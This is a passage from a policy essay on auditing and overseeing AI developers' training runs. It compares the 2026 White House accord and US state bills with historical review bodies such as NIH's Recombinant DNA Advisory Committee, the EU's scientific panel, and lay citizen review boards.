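OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for outside audits of training as well as deployment. However, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

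This leaves developers with more control than the Gujarat factories had under the old system. The factories also chose and paid their auditors, but the state certified the auditors, set the format of their reports and received a copy of each one. The accord's auditor checks a company's controls during training, but does not have to approve a plan before training starts.

Requiring outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting auditors. But it would not ensure that the auditors are independent, because a developer that still hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as the factories did.

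California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in court. State approval would keep out the plainly incompetent, but organisations that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, like the bank regulator that tried to attract banks with lax rules. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require developers to be audited. A public register would help most if it also recorded how often each auditor's clients passed.

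None of the three bills appears to require an auditor's approval before a training run, and no audit under them seems to have been published by December 2026.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Auditors answer the question they are given, but a mixed panel can also debate which questions to ask, because it combines technical experts with people from outside the field. The best-known example is the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH founded in 1974 to advise on experiments with spliced DNA and ran for more than forty years. The committee helped write the guidelines that institutional biosafety committees still apply.

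Almost all the first members of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 members and opened about a third of the seats to people with backgrounds in fields such as law, ethics, public health and the environment. The government chose all the members, and the NIH funded much of the research. But the meetings were public, so outsiders could watch the members disagree.

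Even with its new public members, the committee missed a problem that an outsider later raised in court. In 1983 NIH followed the committee's advice and approved an outdoor test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against genetic engineering, sued, and the next year a federal judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly assessed its effects on the environment.

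The non-scientists had more influence on human gene therapy. The ethicist LeRoy Walters led a subgroup that included scientists, lawyers and other ethicists. In 1985 it published a list of questions that researchers had to answer before treating patients, such as how they would choose the patients, explain the risks to them and protect their privacy. The non-scientists therefore shaped later reviews whether or not they ever changed the result of a vote.

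In 1997 the committee lost its role in approving individual trials, which left the decision to the FDA. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the committee discussed the trial in 1995, some members objected to the risk for fairly healthy volunteers, and the researchers agreed to deliver the treatment by a route those members thought safer. The researchers later returned to the original route with the FDA's agreement, and reportedly nobody told the committee. Nobody can know whether the other route would have saved Gelsinger. The members who objected were medical scientists, so the case is better evidence for open discussion and follow-up than for lay membership.

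In 2019, NIH renamed the committee, ended its review of gene therapy trials and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging technologies. Officials argued that the field had become more familiar and that the FDA and local committees could handle it. That was reasonable for routine trials, but much of the FDA's review takes place in private.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union puts independent experts and interest groups on separate bodies. The European Commission selects up to 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms on a scientific panel, which can alert the EU's AI Office to dangers. Companies, civil society groups and academics have seats on the advisory forum.

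Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. The independence rule is stricter than barring reviewers only from their own employer's cases, and it avoids having four company members who must all withdraw together. It also excludes most people who currently train frontier models.

The Commission's power over appointments is a weakness, because the Commission also promotes European AI. Public declarations help outsiders look for ties to companies, but they wouldn't reveal whether the Commission prefers experts who share its priorities. The panel also has no members who represent the public.

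### Do lay members change decisions?

Lay members seldom decide a vote. Suppose a panel has seven experts and two lay members, and each expert independently has an 80% chance of approving a plan. The lay members can change the outcome only if the experts split four to three and both lay members vote the same way. The experts split that way in about 14% of cases. Like the community members of biosafety committees, lay members are more likely to influence a review by asking questions and proposing conditions.

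In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board made up entirely of residents, including a nurse and an engineer. The board heard scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the research with safeguards beyond those NIH required and a city committee to oversee it. These non-specialists produced a detailed decision that most people on both sides could accept. To do so, they needed months of hearings and the chance to hear scientists disagree, which two lay members who receive a technical file a week before a meeting would not have.

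In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses research on human embryos, and the law requires its chair and a majority of its members to come from outside medicine and embryo research. In 2016 it allowed the biologist Kathy Niakan to edit the genes of human embryos, provided that an ethics committee also approved. A body with a lay majority can therefore approve controversial research, though nobody can know whether an all-expert authority would have decided differently.

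There is at best weak evidence that lay members change outcomes. Sceptics can argue that lay members mostly make a decision look fairer than it is, particularly when the agency or company under review chose them. Legitimacy has some value even when outcomes stay the same, because people have a claim to be represented when others expose them to danger. But a panel does not meet that claim if it seats two members of the public and ignores their questions.

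A panel could show what influence its lay members have by recording each member's questions, the applicant's answers and any condition that followed. Lay members would also need pay, training and a small budget to hire their own expert, so they don't have to rely on the applicant to explain the plan. Drawing them at random from willing citizens would prevent both the developer and the minister from choosing them.

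Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for AI than it was in Cambridge, because a developer will hesitate to show its training methods to randomly chosen citizens. The citizens could still read the safety case with the trade secrets removed, hear the evaluators explain what had gone wrong in earlier runs, and question the executives who wanted to proceed. They could ask who would be harmed if the sandbox failed, or why the run could not wait until somebody had fixed the sandbox, without seeing the training code.
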